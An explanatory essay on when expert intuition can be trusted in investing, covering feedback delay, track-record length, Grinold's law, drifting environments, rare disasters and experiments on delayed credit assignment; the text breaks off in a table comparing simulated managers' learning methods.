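# Expert intuition in finance and the problem of slow feedback

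## How intuition is learned and when it can be trusted

Skilled intuition is a quick judgement that is accurate because the expert recognises a pattern learned from past cases. Psychologists have looked for it in chess players, firefighters, nurses, doctors, weather forecasters and investors. They broadly agree that people acquire it by making many similar judgements, finding out how each one turned out, and adjusting. This works badly when outcomes come years after the judgement, come only a few times in a career, or reveal little about whether the judgement was sound. Long-term investing has all three features, as do long-range political forecasting and some parts of medicine.

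An investor might buy a company because they expect its business to be worth far more in ten years. By the next morning they know how the market moved, which has almost no bearing on that view. A year later the accounts show whether sales grew as expected. The investor has to wait the full ten years to learn whether the view was right, and by then a recession, a change in interest rates or a new management may have affected the result as much as anything they foresaw. Even if the price has doubled, they still have to check how much similar companies rose, since only the excess return (the return above that of a benchmark of similar risk) is evidence about the choice. This gives the investor one result, and a forty-year career has room for only four such periods end to end, though an investor who holds many companies at once will collect more outcomes.

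The feedback delay is the time between a judgement and its outcome. How much harm it does depends on what people need from feedback.

### Intuition as recognition

The standard account of intuition comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In 1992 he argued that an expert notices a cue, meaning some telling feature of the situation, which brings back what they learned from earlier cases, and that this memory tells them the answer. Intuition, he concluded, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopted this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features they recognise it by, and on this account a doctor who senses what is wrong with a patient is doing the same kind of thing with different memories.

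Some of the early experimental evidence came from chess. As Larrick and Feiler recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), William Chase and Simon showed players a board briefly and then asked them to recall it. Masters did much better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. So the masters' advantage came from having seen those configurations, or similar ones, many times before, rather than from better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

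Klein found something similar among firefighters. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by Klein's company ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions". For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco went on to interview 26 commanders, who had served 23 years on average. Each described one non-routine fire, and the interviewers then went back over it along a timeline. Across all the fires, they marked 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander had recognized a familiar kind of situation and gone straight to the action that usually suits it.

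After recognizing the situation, the commander imagines carrying out the first action that comes to mind, does it if it seems likely to work, changes it if it has a flaw, and turns to the next most plausible action only if no change would fix it. Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. Their evidence is limited because it consists of people's memories of what they had thought, often months earlier. The interviewers also had to infer many of the alternatives, because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing. However, the interviewers first looked for deliberate comparison of options and considered other explanations only when they couldn't find it, so their method was biased against the result they got.

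The other well-known case is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of neonatal nurses, which Kahneman and Klein describe. The nurses could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but they could not at first explain how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

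*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes such patterns in more detail for a different illness, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the infants who develop it. Nearly every early sign has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone, and most appear at some point in any infant's stay. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling abdomen, made the nurses watchful. When the same signs came with a change of colour or activity, the nurses usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. Militello expected 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in intensive care, to use different strategies from five nurses who had one to three years there. She found few differences and suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the task. Five nurses are too few to settle that, but the suggestion is plausible for work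 in which cases keep arriving and each infant soon gets visibly better or worse. After two years, an investor with a ten-year horizon has not yet seen the final result of any investment.

None of these interviews measured how often the experts were right. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, but Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently, and have a high reputation, while predicting nothing. They therefore insist on superior performance that can be reproduced. The nurses meet that standard fairly well because laboratory results can confirm their judgments, but an investor's reputation is much harder to check.

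### Two conditions for trusting it

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and left each interview convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure of them. He called this the illusion of validity. He spent his career documenting the errors of experts. Klein had spent his admiring them, so the two expected to disagree when they began writing together.

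They eventually agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer adequately valid cues, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Validity is how reliably the cues available at the time of judgement are related to the outcome. It is a property of the task, not the person, and the person need not be able to name the cues. Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where a good player can learn to recognise favourable bets even though many of them lose.

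Plenty of one condition cannot make up for a lack of the other. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a fair coin. A person could call thousands of flips, hear each result immediately, and still not improve, because there is nothing to learn. Differences in validity can also affect accuracy much more than differences between people do. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that the accuracy of temperature and precipitation forecasts varied much more from task to task than from forecaster to forecaster, and that the predictability of the task was an excellent guide to accuracy.

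How confident a person feels is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends on how well the available information fits together, so weak evidence that all points the same way produces a firm belief. An intuition that comes from long practice feels like one that comes from a superficial resemblance. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring the feeling and asking about the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

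They think that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term tasks, which may rightly make them confident in that work. But the feedback on their failures in long-term judgement is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". These professionals then bring the same confidence to long-term work, where they haven't earned it.

Klein and Kahneman still disagreed on some points. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that decisions such as acquisitions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, even though they do not take place in high-validity environments. Kahneman would trust an intuition only about things the person had dealt with many times. An investor who buys a whole business and plans to run it for a decade is making the kind of decision they disagreed about. They agreed about picking individual stocks,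 and Klein himself gave brokers choosing shares as an example of judgements not to trust.

### Which professions have it, and for which tasks

Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and were unimpressed by the experts. Cognitive psychologists had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. Kahneman and Klein (2009) list the occupations that Shanteau's review placed on each side.

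| What the evidence showed | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance by experienced professionals | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
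| Expertise in some tasks and not in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau looked for features of the tasks that would explain the division. Predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback and material that does not change while the expert examines it all favoured expertise. These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects using the lists. A stockbroker, for example, faces unpredictable prices, poor feedback and the changeable behaviour of other people, and the stockbroker's place on the list does not show which of these hinders expertise.

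Kahneman and Klein proposed the idea of fractionated expertise because some occupations appear on both sides. A professional with fractionated expertise is skilled at some tasks but has little or no skill at others that seem to belong to the same job. They think this is normal for experts. An auditor, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Their example from finance is an analyst who can judge whether a firm is likely to succeed commercially, but whose skill at this does not enable them to judge whether the firm's shares are underpriced.

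Larrick and Feiler explain how an analyst can value a company skillfully and still be unable to profit from the valuation. Many cues bear on a company's value, including its earnings, research spending and competitors, and analysts tend to converge on a figure. A fairly simple rule, multiplying the company's earnings per share by the market's prevailing price-to-earnings ratio, gets close to that figure. If a company earns $5 a share and the ratio is 20, the rule gives $100. An analyst who works this out correctly has shown some skill, but can't profit from it if the shares already trade at $100. To profit, the analyst has to know something about the company's future that other competent analysts have failed to put into the price.

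They draw the same lesson from American football. Any professional team's scouts could judge college players better than novices could, but they cannot consistently outperform other teams' scouts because every team has invested heavily in the same skill.

On this view, share prices are unpredictable partly because of expertise, and an investor can be right about a business and still lose money by paying too much for it. Learning is difficult because investors get clearer feedback on their judgment of the business than on their choice of shares. When a company grows as an investor predicted, this confirms the investor's understanding of companies, but the investor may easily mistake it for confirmation of a talent for picking shares.

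### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can mislead even when it is prompt and plentiful. The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the term "wicked" for environments that teach false lessons. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician made these predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and they kept coming true because the physician's unwashed hands spread the disease from one patient to the next.

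Hogarth (2001) described wicked learning environments as those where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and ties each outcome to the judgement that led to it. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by comparing the learning setting, where a person learns how things are related, with the target setting, where the person uses that knowledge to predict or choose. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked when it differs systematically.

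Their running example is a personnel manager who has learned from past applicants how well a test predicts job performance. If new applicants resemble the old ones, the environment is kind, even when the test is only roughly accurate. It is wicked if the manager has seen results only for the people who were hired, or if the local university has lowered its standards and the manager hasn't noticed that the strongest candidates no longer apply. It is also wicked if new recruits with high scores get the best mentors, because their later success will make the test look more accurate than it is. In the extreme case, the manager relies on something unrelated to performance, such as physical appearance, and the setting in which the manager learned has nothing in common with the one in which the manager now makes predictions.

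Hogarth and colleagues note that predictions can be worse in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in some wicked ones. But more experience tends to help in the kind environment, because random errors tend to cancel as cases accumulate. When the record is systematically skewed, as in a wicked environment, a larger sample may only make the learner surer of the wrong conclusion.

For an investor, the learning setting is the companies bought ten or more years ago, and the target setting is the companies on sale today. Even a complete and accurate record of the old purchases will mislead the investor if the economy has since changed in ways they have not allowed for. Delay is different from distortion, but a long delay can thus turn a kind environment into a wicked one.

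### Keeping score

Outcome feedback is information about how the thing judged or predicted turned out. If an investor expects a company's sales to grow by 10% next year and they grow by 4%, the 4% is outcome feedback. It shows that the forecast was six percentage points too high, but not whether the investor misjudged the product, the competition or the economy. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier decision, or which part of it, produced an outcome.

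Many judgements are better stated as probabilities, which a single outcome cannot show to be right or wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An investor who assigns a 70% probability to each of twenty events is well calibrated if about fourteen of them happen. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident of their predictions are typically right only about 70% of the time.

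A forecaster needs more than good calibration to be useful. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters, pairs calibration with discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. If three in ten companies in an industry beat the market, someone who gives each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

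The Brier score combines these qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose the best probability that anyone could give on the available evidence is p, and a forecaster states q. The score to be expected on average is

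p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the term (q − p)², which is zero when the stated probability q equals p, so honest forecasts get the best average score. The remainder, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves. It is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. If the cues never shift the probability of an event away from one half, skill and practice cannot bring the average score below 0.25. The formula gives an average over many forecasts, so a forecaster who rightly says 70% will still get the bad score of 0.49 three times in ten.

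### Four separate obstacles

Low validity, delay, rarity and distortion can each stop a person from learning, and writers often don't distinguish between them. Larrick and Feiler separate predictability from the quality of feedback, but they call feedback "wicked" whether it is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* uses the same word for delayed, noisy, incomplete and misleading feedback. It also credits the distinction between kind and wicked environments to Kahneman and Klein, who credit it to Hogarth.

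Each obstacle can occur without the others. The coin has no valid cues, though its feedback is instant, unlimited and accurate. The typhoid doctor got prompt and plentiful feedback, but it was distorted. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The outcome of such a fire comes quickly, but hardly anyone has met one before, so the obstacle is rarity. Delay on its own is harder to find in real life. An investor would face only delay if they bought a hundred unrelated companies on one day, for reasons that did bear on the companies' prospects, and received complete and accurate results for every company ten years later.

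In practice, delay contributes to some of the other obstacles, because it makes completed cases rare within a career and gives events time to distort the record. Each obstacle still needs a different remedy. Earlier signs of the outcome would help against delay, and pooling many people's cases would help against rarity. A distorted record needs to be corrected or completed, and adding more cases with the same distortion would do harm. Where validity is low but not zero, a statistical model may use the weak cues more consistently than a person can. If validity is zero, the only remedy is to ask a different question.

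Kahneman and Klein argue that public information contains almost no valid cues to how a particular stock will do, because the price would already reflect them. They report no measurements of investors' results, and their argument leaves room for investors who have private information or who interpret public information better than others do. If they are right, slow feedback is not the main obstacle to learning to pick shares, because even an investor who learned the ten-year result of every purchase the next morning would find almost no pattern to learn. Another possibility is that valid cues exist but investors seldom get enough clear results to learn them. In that case, experience should improve the results of investors whose outcomes come quickly and often, and skilled investors should keep beating their benchmarks from one period to the next. Researchers can test both predictions against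 the records of traders and fund managers.

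## How slow and rare outcomes limit even an ideal learner

An investor with no skill may still beat the benchmark for years. Even a learner who forgets nothing and weighs every result correctly needs a minimum number of outcomes to tell that investor from a skilled one. Before asking whether real fund managers have skill, it helps to know how long a track record must be to reveal it.

### How long a track record has to be

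Suppose a fund beats its benchmark by an average of 2% a year, and its yearly excess return has a standard deviation of 4%. Its information ratio, which is the average excess return divided by that standard deviation, is 0.5. Luck can easily outweigh the 2% in a single year, but good and bad luck partly cancel over several years. If the years are independent, the standard error of the observed average (its typical distance from the true average) is 4%/√T after T years.

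The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error. Cochrane, a finance economist, writes it this way in notes on mutual fund research. With α for the average excess return and ω for its standard deviation,

t = α / (ω/√T) = (α/ω) × √T = information ratio × √years.

By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously at a t-statistic of about 2, which luck alone would produce roughly one time in forty. The fund in the example needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach that level. A fund with a ratio of 0.2 needs 100 years, and one with a ratio of 1 needs 4 years.

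These figures slightly understate the time needed. After 16 years the fund's t-statistic will be 2 on average, so about half of all equally good funds will still fall below 2. The fund needs about 25 years to have an 80% chance of passing even a looser test, one that 5% of unskilled funds would pass.

Short records are therefore weak evidence of skill. The Australian investment site Firstlinks uses the same formula to calculate that a manager with no skill has a 17% chance of showing an information ratio of 1 over a single year. Among sixty such managers, about ten would have a year like that. The 2019 paper *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* used real returns to test a strategy whose Sharpe ratio (its return above the interest rate on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns) was twice that of one benchmark and four times that of another.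 Establishing with 95% confidence that the strategy was really better would have taken 117 years of monthly returns for the closer benchmark and 52 years for the other.

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the precision of an estimated average return depends on the length of the calendar period, however many observations the investor takes within it. A year's daily returns add up to the year's return, so they give no more information about the average than the first and last prices do. Merton estimated the standard deviation of the American market's yearly return at 20.4% for 1926 to 1978. After those 52 years, the standard error of the average was 20.4%/√52, or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range about 11 points wide. Volatility is much easier to learn, because daily data give an estimate about nineteen times as precise as annual data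 from the same period. An investor can therefore learn how volatile a fund is within months, but still not know after decades whether it is any good.

An ideal learner would shift their beliefs a little with every result rather than wait for a t-statistic of 2, and might reasonably act on weak evidence if acting cost little. But the evidence would still strengthen only with the square root of time.

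### Counting right and wrong calls

Suppose an investor is right 55% of the time when predicting whether a share will beat its benchmark, and a guesser is right 50% of the time. Over 20 predictions, the investor can expect to get 11 correct and the guesser 10, but the guesser will get 11 or more correct about two times in five.

Over 620 independent calls, the guesser can expect 310 hits, with a standard deviation of about 12, and has only a 5% chance of reaching 331. The investor can expect 341 and has an 80% chance of reaching 331. So about 620 calls are enough for a test that passes 5% of guessers and 80% of investors with this much skill. The general formula is

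number of calls ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (hit rate − 0.5)²,

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Halving the edge quadruples the number of calls.

| True hit rate | Independent calls needed | Time at 20 calls a year | Time at 500 calls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | about 2,500 | 124 years | 5 years |
| 55% | about 620 | 31 years | 15 months |
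| 60% | about 150 | 8 years | 4 months |

An investor and a trader could have the same hit rate, but the trader would know it in little over a year, while the investor would be close to retirement before finding out. Even 620 calls are only enough to show whether the investor has some skill. An investor who relies on two kinds of cue and wants to know whether each works needs about that many calls of each kind. Counting hits also leaves out the size of each gain or loss, and some ways of scoring judgements reduce the noise.

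### Grinold's law and the number of independent bets

In 1989 Richard Grinold published what he called the fundamental law of active management, which connects these two calculations. As Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it,

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

The information coefficient measures skill on a single bet. It is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the returns that follow, excluding the part of each return that comes from benchmark movements. Breadth is the number of independent bets. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management*, part of its 2026 curriculum for investment analysts, measures it as independent decisions per year.

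For calls that are right or wrong, with gains and losses of equal size, the information coefficient is twice the hit rate minus one, so a hit rate of 55% gives 0.10. At 20 calls a year, the information ratio is 0.10 × √20, or about 0.45. At 500 calls it is about 2.2. Multiplying by the square root of the number of years gives

t = information coefficient × √(total number of independent bets).

With 620 bets this comes to about 2.5, the sum of 1.645 and 0.84 in the earlier formula. Calendar time matters only because it takes time to make independent bets. Making more bets therefore helps, but checking prices more often does not, because an investor who looks at one holding every day still has one bet.

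Most investors have far fewer independent bets than holdings. An investor who holds 20 companies, each for ten years, replaces two a year. With a hit rate of 55%, this investor would need 310 years to complete 620 bets. An information ratio of 0.5 from two bets a year would require a hit rate of about 68%. Measuring the same holdings every year adds little information, because the ten-year returns to 2020 and to 2021 share nine years. A forty-year career contains 31 such overlapping periods, but they provide little more information than the four separate ones.

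Bets made at the same time also overlap if they depend on the same thing. An investor who buys 20 exporters because their home currency looks too strong has really made one bet on the currency. When every pair of N results has the same correlation c, their average is only as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent results. With a correlation of just 0.1, 20 calls count as about seven. If the 20 yearly calls in the table were correlated to that degree, the 31 years would become 90. Adding positions soon stops helping, because the formula can never exceed 1/c, which is ten in this case.

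Menchero found a similar loss in large portfolios. Breadth equals the number of stocks, as many practitioners assume, only when the parts of their returns that the benchmark does not explain are uncorrelated. For 2,500 such stocks, the square root of breadth is 50. Menchero then let a single common factor drive both the forecasts and some of the risk, with a volatility only 5% as large as the risk specific to each stock. The square root of breadth fell below 20, so the 2,500 stocks were equivalent to fewer than 400 independent bets. Menchero also describes a result by Ding and Martin (2015) that when forecasting skill varies from period to period, the information ratio cannot exceed the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation, however many stocks the investor adds. If the coefficient averages 0.05 a year with a standard deviation of 0.10, the ceiling is 0.5, and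 the investor must again wait 16 years.

Grinold's law gives the best ratio an investor could achieve with known skill and no restrictions on the portfolio. Real investors have to estimate their skill, and CFA Institute lists this uncertainty and the difficulty of defining breadth among the law's limitations. *Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2020) argues from a simulation that applications of the law are often unreliable and self-defeating when investors use it to justify adding securities or trading more often. This is a serious objection to designing a portfolio around the law, but it matters much less here, because errors in estimating skill would only lengthen the wait.

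### Delay and rarity in a stable world

An investor with a ten-year horizon receives outcomes that are both slow and rare, and a simple illustrative model can separate the two effects. Its numbers do not come from any market. A learner wants to estimate the value of a cue. Each outcome equals the cue's true value plus noise with variance s². The learner makes r judgements a year, and each outcome arrives D years after its judgement.

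If the true value never changes, the learner has r(T − D) outcomes after T years, and the variance of the error in their estimate is

s² / (r(T − D)).

A delay of D years keeps the learner D years behind but doesn't change how fast results arrive once they start. A low rate of outcomes slows learning permanently. With s = 1, a learner who gets 100 outcomes a year needs one year of results to reduce the error variance to 0.01, while a learner who gets four a year needs 25. A five-year delay raises these times to six years and 30 years. The learner with 100 outcomes a year and a five-year delay therefore reaches that variance 19 years sooner than the learner with four a year and no delay.

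Computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion about programs that learn by making repeated choices. They measure a program's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best single choice would have done in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that delay adds to regret when outcomes come from a fixed random process, but multiplies it when outcomes can change arbitrarily, as if an opponent were choosing them. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the extra regret under a fixed process depends on how many results are missing at a time and does not grow with the length of the run, so delay is a fairly mild problem in that case. The extra regret does grow with the length of the run when outcomes can change arbitrarily.

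### When the world drifts

Cues lose their value as competitors discover them, and industries change. Suppose the true value now takes small random steps, with a variance of q a year. Old outcomes gradually lose relevance, so the learner's error no longer shrinks towards zero.

The size of the lasting error follows from a balance. Let P be the variance of the learner's error. A single outcome reduces P to Ps²/(P + s²), which is close to P − P²/s² when P is small compared with s². So r outcomes a year remove about rP²/s², while drift adds q. The error settles where these are equal, at P = s√(q/r). Delay then adds a separate amount. An outcome that arrives today is evidence about the value D years ago, and since then the value has moved by a random amount with variance qD. The lasting error variance is therefore

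s√(q/r) + qD.

With s = 1 and q = 0.01, the model gives these results:

| Outcomes a year | Delay | Error from noise and drift | Error from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost none | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 5 years | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | almost none | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 5 years | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The balance is a close approximation. WPI's *ECE531 Homework Assignment Number 10 Solution* (2011), from an engineering course, contains the exact formula for the Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a moving quantity. Before accounting for delay, the formula gives just under 0.01 for 100 outcomes a year and 0.049 for four.

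Since drift adds 0.01 a year, a total of 0.10 equals ten years of drift. After a whole career, the learner with four outcomes a year and a five-year delay knows no more than someone who was told the exact value ten years ago and has learned nothing since. The learner with 100 prompt outcomes knows as much as someone who was told it one year ago.

Delay is much more harmful here than in the stable world. Collecting more cases reduces the error from noise but does not reduce qD. An investor who pooled results with a thousand colleagues would still be learning about the world of five years ago. In *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023) found a comparable interaction for learning programs. In the performance guarantee for one of their algorithms, the average delay is multiplied by the total amount of change under a square root.

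Mora and Nemenman (2019), in *Physical limit to concentration sensing in a changing environment*, derived the same lasting error, without the delay term, for a cell that tracks the concentration of a chemical by making the best possible use of the random arrival of molecules at a receptor. The best length of memory is the geometric mean of the time between arrivals and the time over which the concentration changes. In the investing example, this is one year for the learner with 100 outcomes a year and five years for the learner with four. The slower learner is in effect always working from about 20 outcomes, even after forty years have supplied 160, because new outcomes only replace those that have gone out of date.

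An ideal learner also has to know how fast the world is changing. By Mora and Nemenman's formula, a learner who thinks the world is four times as stable as it is will have an error variance 25% larger than necessary. If the learner overestimates stability by a factor of a hundred, the variance is about five times as large as necessary.

Financial data rarely show how fast conditions change. In *The Performance of Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios*, Alti, Johnson and Titman (2021) studied four well-known strategies, including one that buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value and bets against expensive ones. If returns are independent over time, that strategy's average return from 1963 to 2019 has a t-statistic of 2.4, which looks like good evidence that it works. But the expected return may change over time. If half of a change in the expected return takes five years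 to fade, the standard errors of all four strategies more than double, and the t-statistic of 2.4 falls below 1.2. Doubling a standard error is equivalent to discarding three quarters of the data. They could not estimate at all precisely how long these changes last, and they found that after 56 years of data, investors who updated their beliefs correctly would still disagree if they had started with different beliefs about persistence.

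### Disasters that have not happened yet

Rare disasters are harder to learn about because most records contain none. A long quiet period is some evidence that a disaster is unlikely, and the rule of three measures how much. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to fellow surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has a chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, np is about 3 when p is small, so the upper limit is

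p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch and colleagues applied this to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the absence of these outcomes was compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12% per operation. They concluded that a small series provides hardly any evidence about safety.

After 30 years without a crash, an investor can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of one is below about 10%. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take 300 years without a crash. Suppose a fund sells insurance against crashes, earning 2% in each quiet year and losing 30% in a crash. It breaks even if crashes come one year in sixteen, so it needs about 48 quiet years to show that the business is profitable. The track-record formula would require only a few years, because the fund earns almost exactly 2% in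 every quiet year, so its excess return barely varies and its t-statistic quickly becomes enormous. The formula fails because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from years without a crash.

Even after the first crash, a learner still knows little about how likely crashes are. One crash in 30 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance anywhere between about 0.1% and 17%.

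Some statisticians think people should not rely on the rule of three alone. It gives a pessimistic limit, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from everything known about the event before the record began, then working with the full range of uncertainty. This is good advice for an ideal learner, but with so few events the conclusion will depend heavily on the starting point. An investor might start from crashes in other countries and earlier centuries, which gives many more years to count, though a crash that hits twenty countries at once is much closer to one event than to twenty.

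## Why people learn less from a delayed outcome than from a prompt one

An ideal learner who gets every result five years late is always five years behind, but still learns everything they can from each result, because they know which judgement it belongs to and remember exactly what they believed when they made it. People are often wrong about both. The experiments on this are short, and none follows anyone for ten years, but they show several ways in which people can learn less from a late outcome than an ideal learner would.

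### Working out what caused the result

A delayed outcome is harder to learn from partly because it is harder to tell which decisions contributed to it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose an investor buys shares in a company because its customers seem loyal, then buys more when the price falls in the second year. A new chief executive arrives in the fourth year, interest rates drop in the sixth, and by the tenth the shares have tripled. To learn from this, the investor has to recall their decisions and judge which could have affected the result, and how long each would have taken to do so. They then have to separate those effects from the effects of the new chief executive and the lower interest rates, and adjust the belief behind the decision that mattered. A golfer who slices a ball hardly faces this problem, because the swing has just happened and little else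 has happened since.

Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, tested a simple version of the problem by having 40 students and researchers choose between shapes. On each trial, a participant saw two shapes, touched one, and saw whether they had earned a point. The pairs were always A and B, C and D, or E and F, in a shuffled order. Choosing A earned a point at once. Choosing C earned a point that arrived one to five trials later, when E and F were on the screen, whichever of those two the participant touched. Choosing B or D earned nothing.

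Nobody told the participants any of this. Almost all of them learned to choose A, but over as many as 501 trials they chose C only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Nine people reached the target of choosing C at least eight times in ten, twice in a row. Some of them may have been lucky, since eight others came to prefer D just as strongly. Another 26 people developed a clear preference for E or F. Neither shape had any effect on the points, but one of them was always the last thing the participant had touched when a late point arrived.

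Hirata and colleagues then told ten new participants that one pair contained a shape with a delayed reward, without saying which shape. All ten reached the target, half of them within about 105 trials. So the first group had mostly failed because they did not know to look for a delayed effect, not because the task overloaded their memories. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on autism therapy, describes similar results from research on causal learning, where a delay does much less harm if the learner knows the relevant timeframe.

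A learner can also solve the problem without understanding it. Hirata's group ran simple computer programs that spread credit for each reward over all recent choices, giving less to older ones. Over hundreds of trials, the irrelevant choices earned about equal credit, so C gradually gained more credit than D. This worked only when the program's record of past choices faded slowly enough to span the delay. An investor using this method would have to spread credit over everything they had done in ten years, and would need far more results than a career provides.

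When several decisions lead to one result, people may also change whichever is easiest to change. Players in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) used one AI system for defence and another for offence, and learned their results only after a whole sequence of connected moves. Many kept the same overall defence from one game to the next, even after extremely bad results, but those who had launched their offence early often switched to launching it late. The paper interprets this as misplaced blame. That is plausible, though changing the timing after a defeat could also be a sensible experiment.

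### Early results count for more

People underuse delayed results even when they know what caused them. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (2026), Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich asked 226 people to choose repeatedly between colours or patterns that were worth different numbers of points. Participants saw one part of the points for each choice immediately and the other part after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards their earnings, which they received at the end of the session, so even an impatient person had no reason to favour the first part.

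Participants favoured the immediate part of an option's outcome over the delayed part, and this bias grew stronger with practice. The immediate part had 2.4 times as much influence on later choices as the delayed part when the options were colours, and 1.4 times as much when they were patterns. With colours, participants picked the better option 88% of the time if its immediate part was the larger one, but only 53% of the time if its delayed part was.

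Cotet and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. People who had spent the first 63 trials watching someone else choose were also biased, so a feeling of responsibility for the latest choice cannot be the whole cause. Eye-tracking showed that participants looked only slightly more at the immediate points, and those who did so most were not consistently the most biased. When participants later ranked the options from memory, their rankings matched the immediate points better than the delayed ones. They seem to have learned the delayed points less well. For about a third of the participants, however, a model with no bias fit best.

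The delay in this experiment lasted a single trial. If the same thing happens over years, an investor will have too favorable a memory of a share that soared at first and then disappointed.

### Misjudging how long an effect takes

An investor may know that some effects come late and still be wrong about how late. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, built a model of this mistake. A manager divides 100 units of workers' time among three activities, such as improving the production process, maintaining machines and making the product. If the manager gives them A₁, A₂ and A₃ units, output is

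A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6).

This problem is easy when every activity takes effect at once. The best division is 50, 33 and 17 units, which gives an output of 36.4. Output has no other peaks where a learner could get stuck, and the formula never changes. Rahmandad and colleagues gave the problem to four simulated managers, who learned in different ways.

| Way of learning | What the manager does | Output reached with no delay (% of best) | Output lost for each period of error about the delay (percentage points) |
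|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Does more of whatever they were doing when output was high | 94 | 0.7 |
| Myopic search | Tries small random changes and keeps those that beat the recent average | 97 | 1.2 |
| Correlation | Does more of any activity that has risen and fallen with output | 100 | 1.8 |
| Regression | Knows the form of the formula and estimates its exponents from all past results | 100 | 2.6 |

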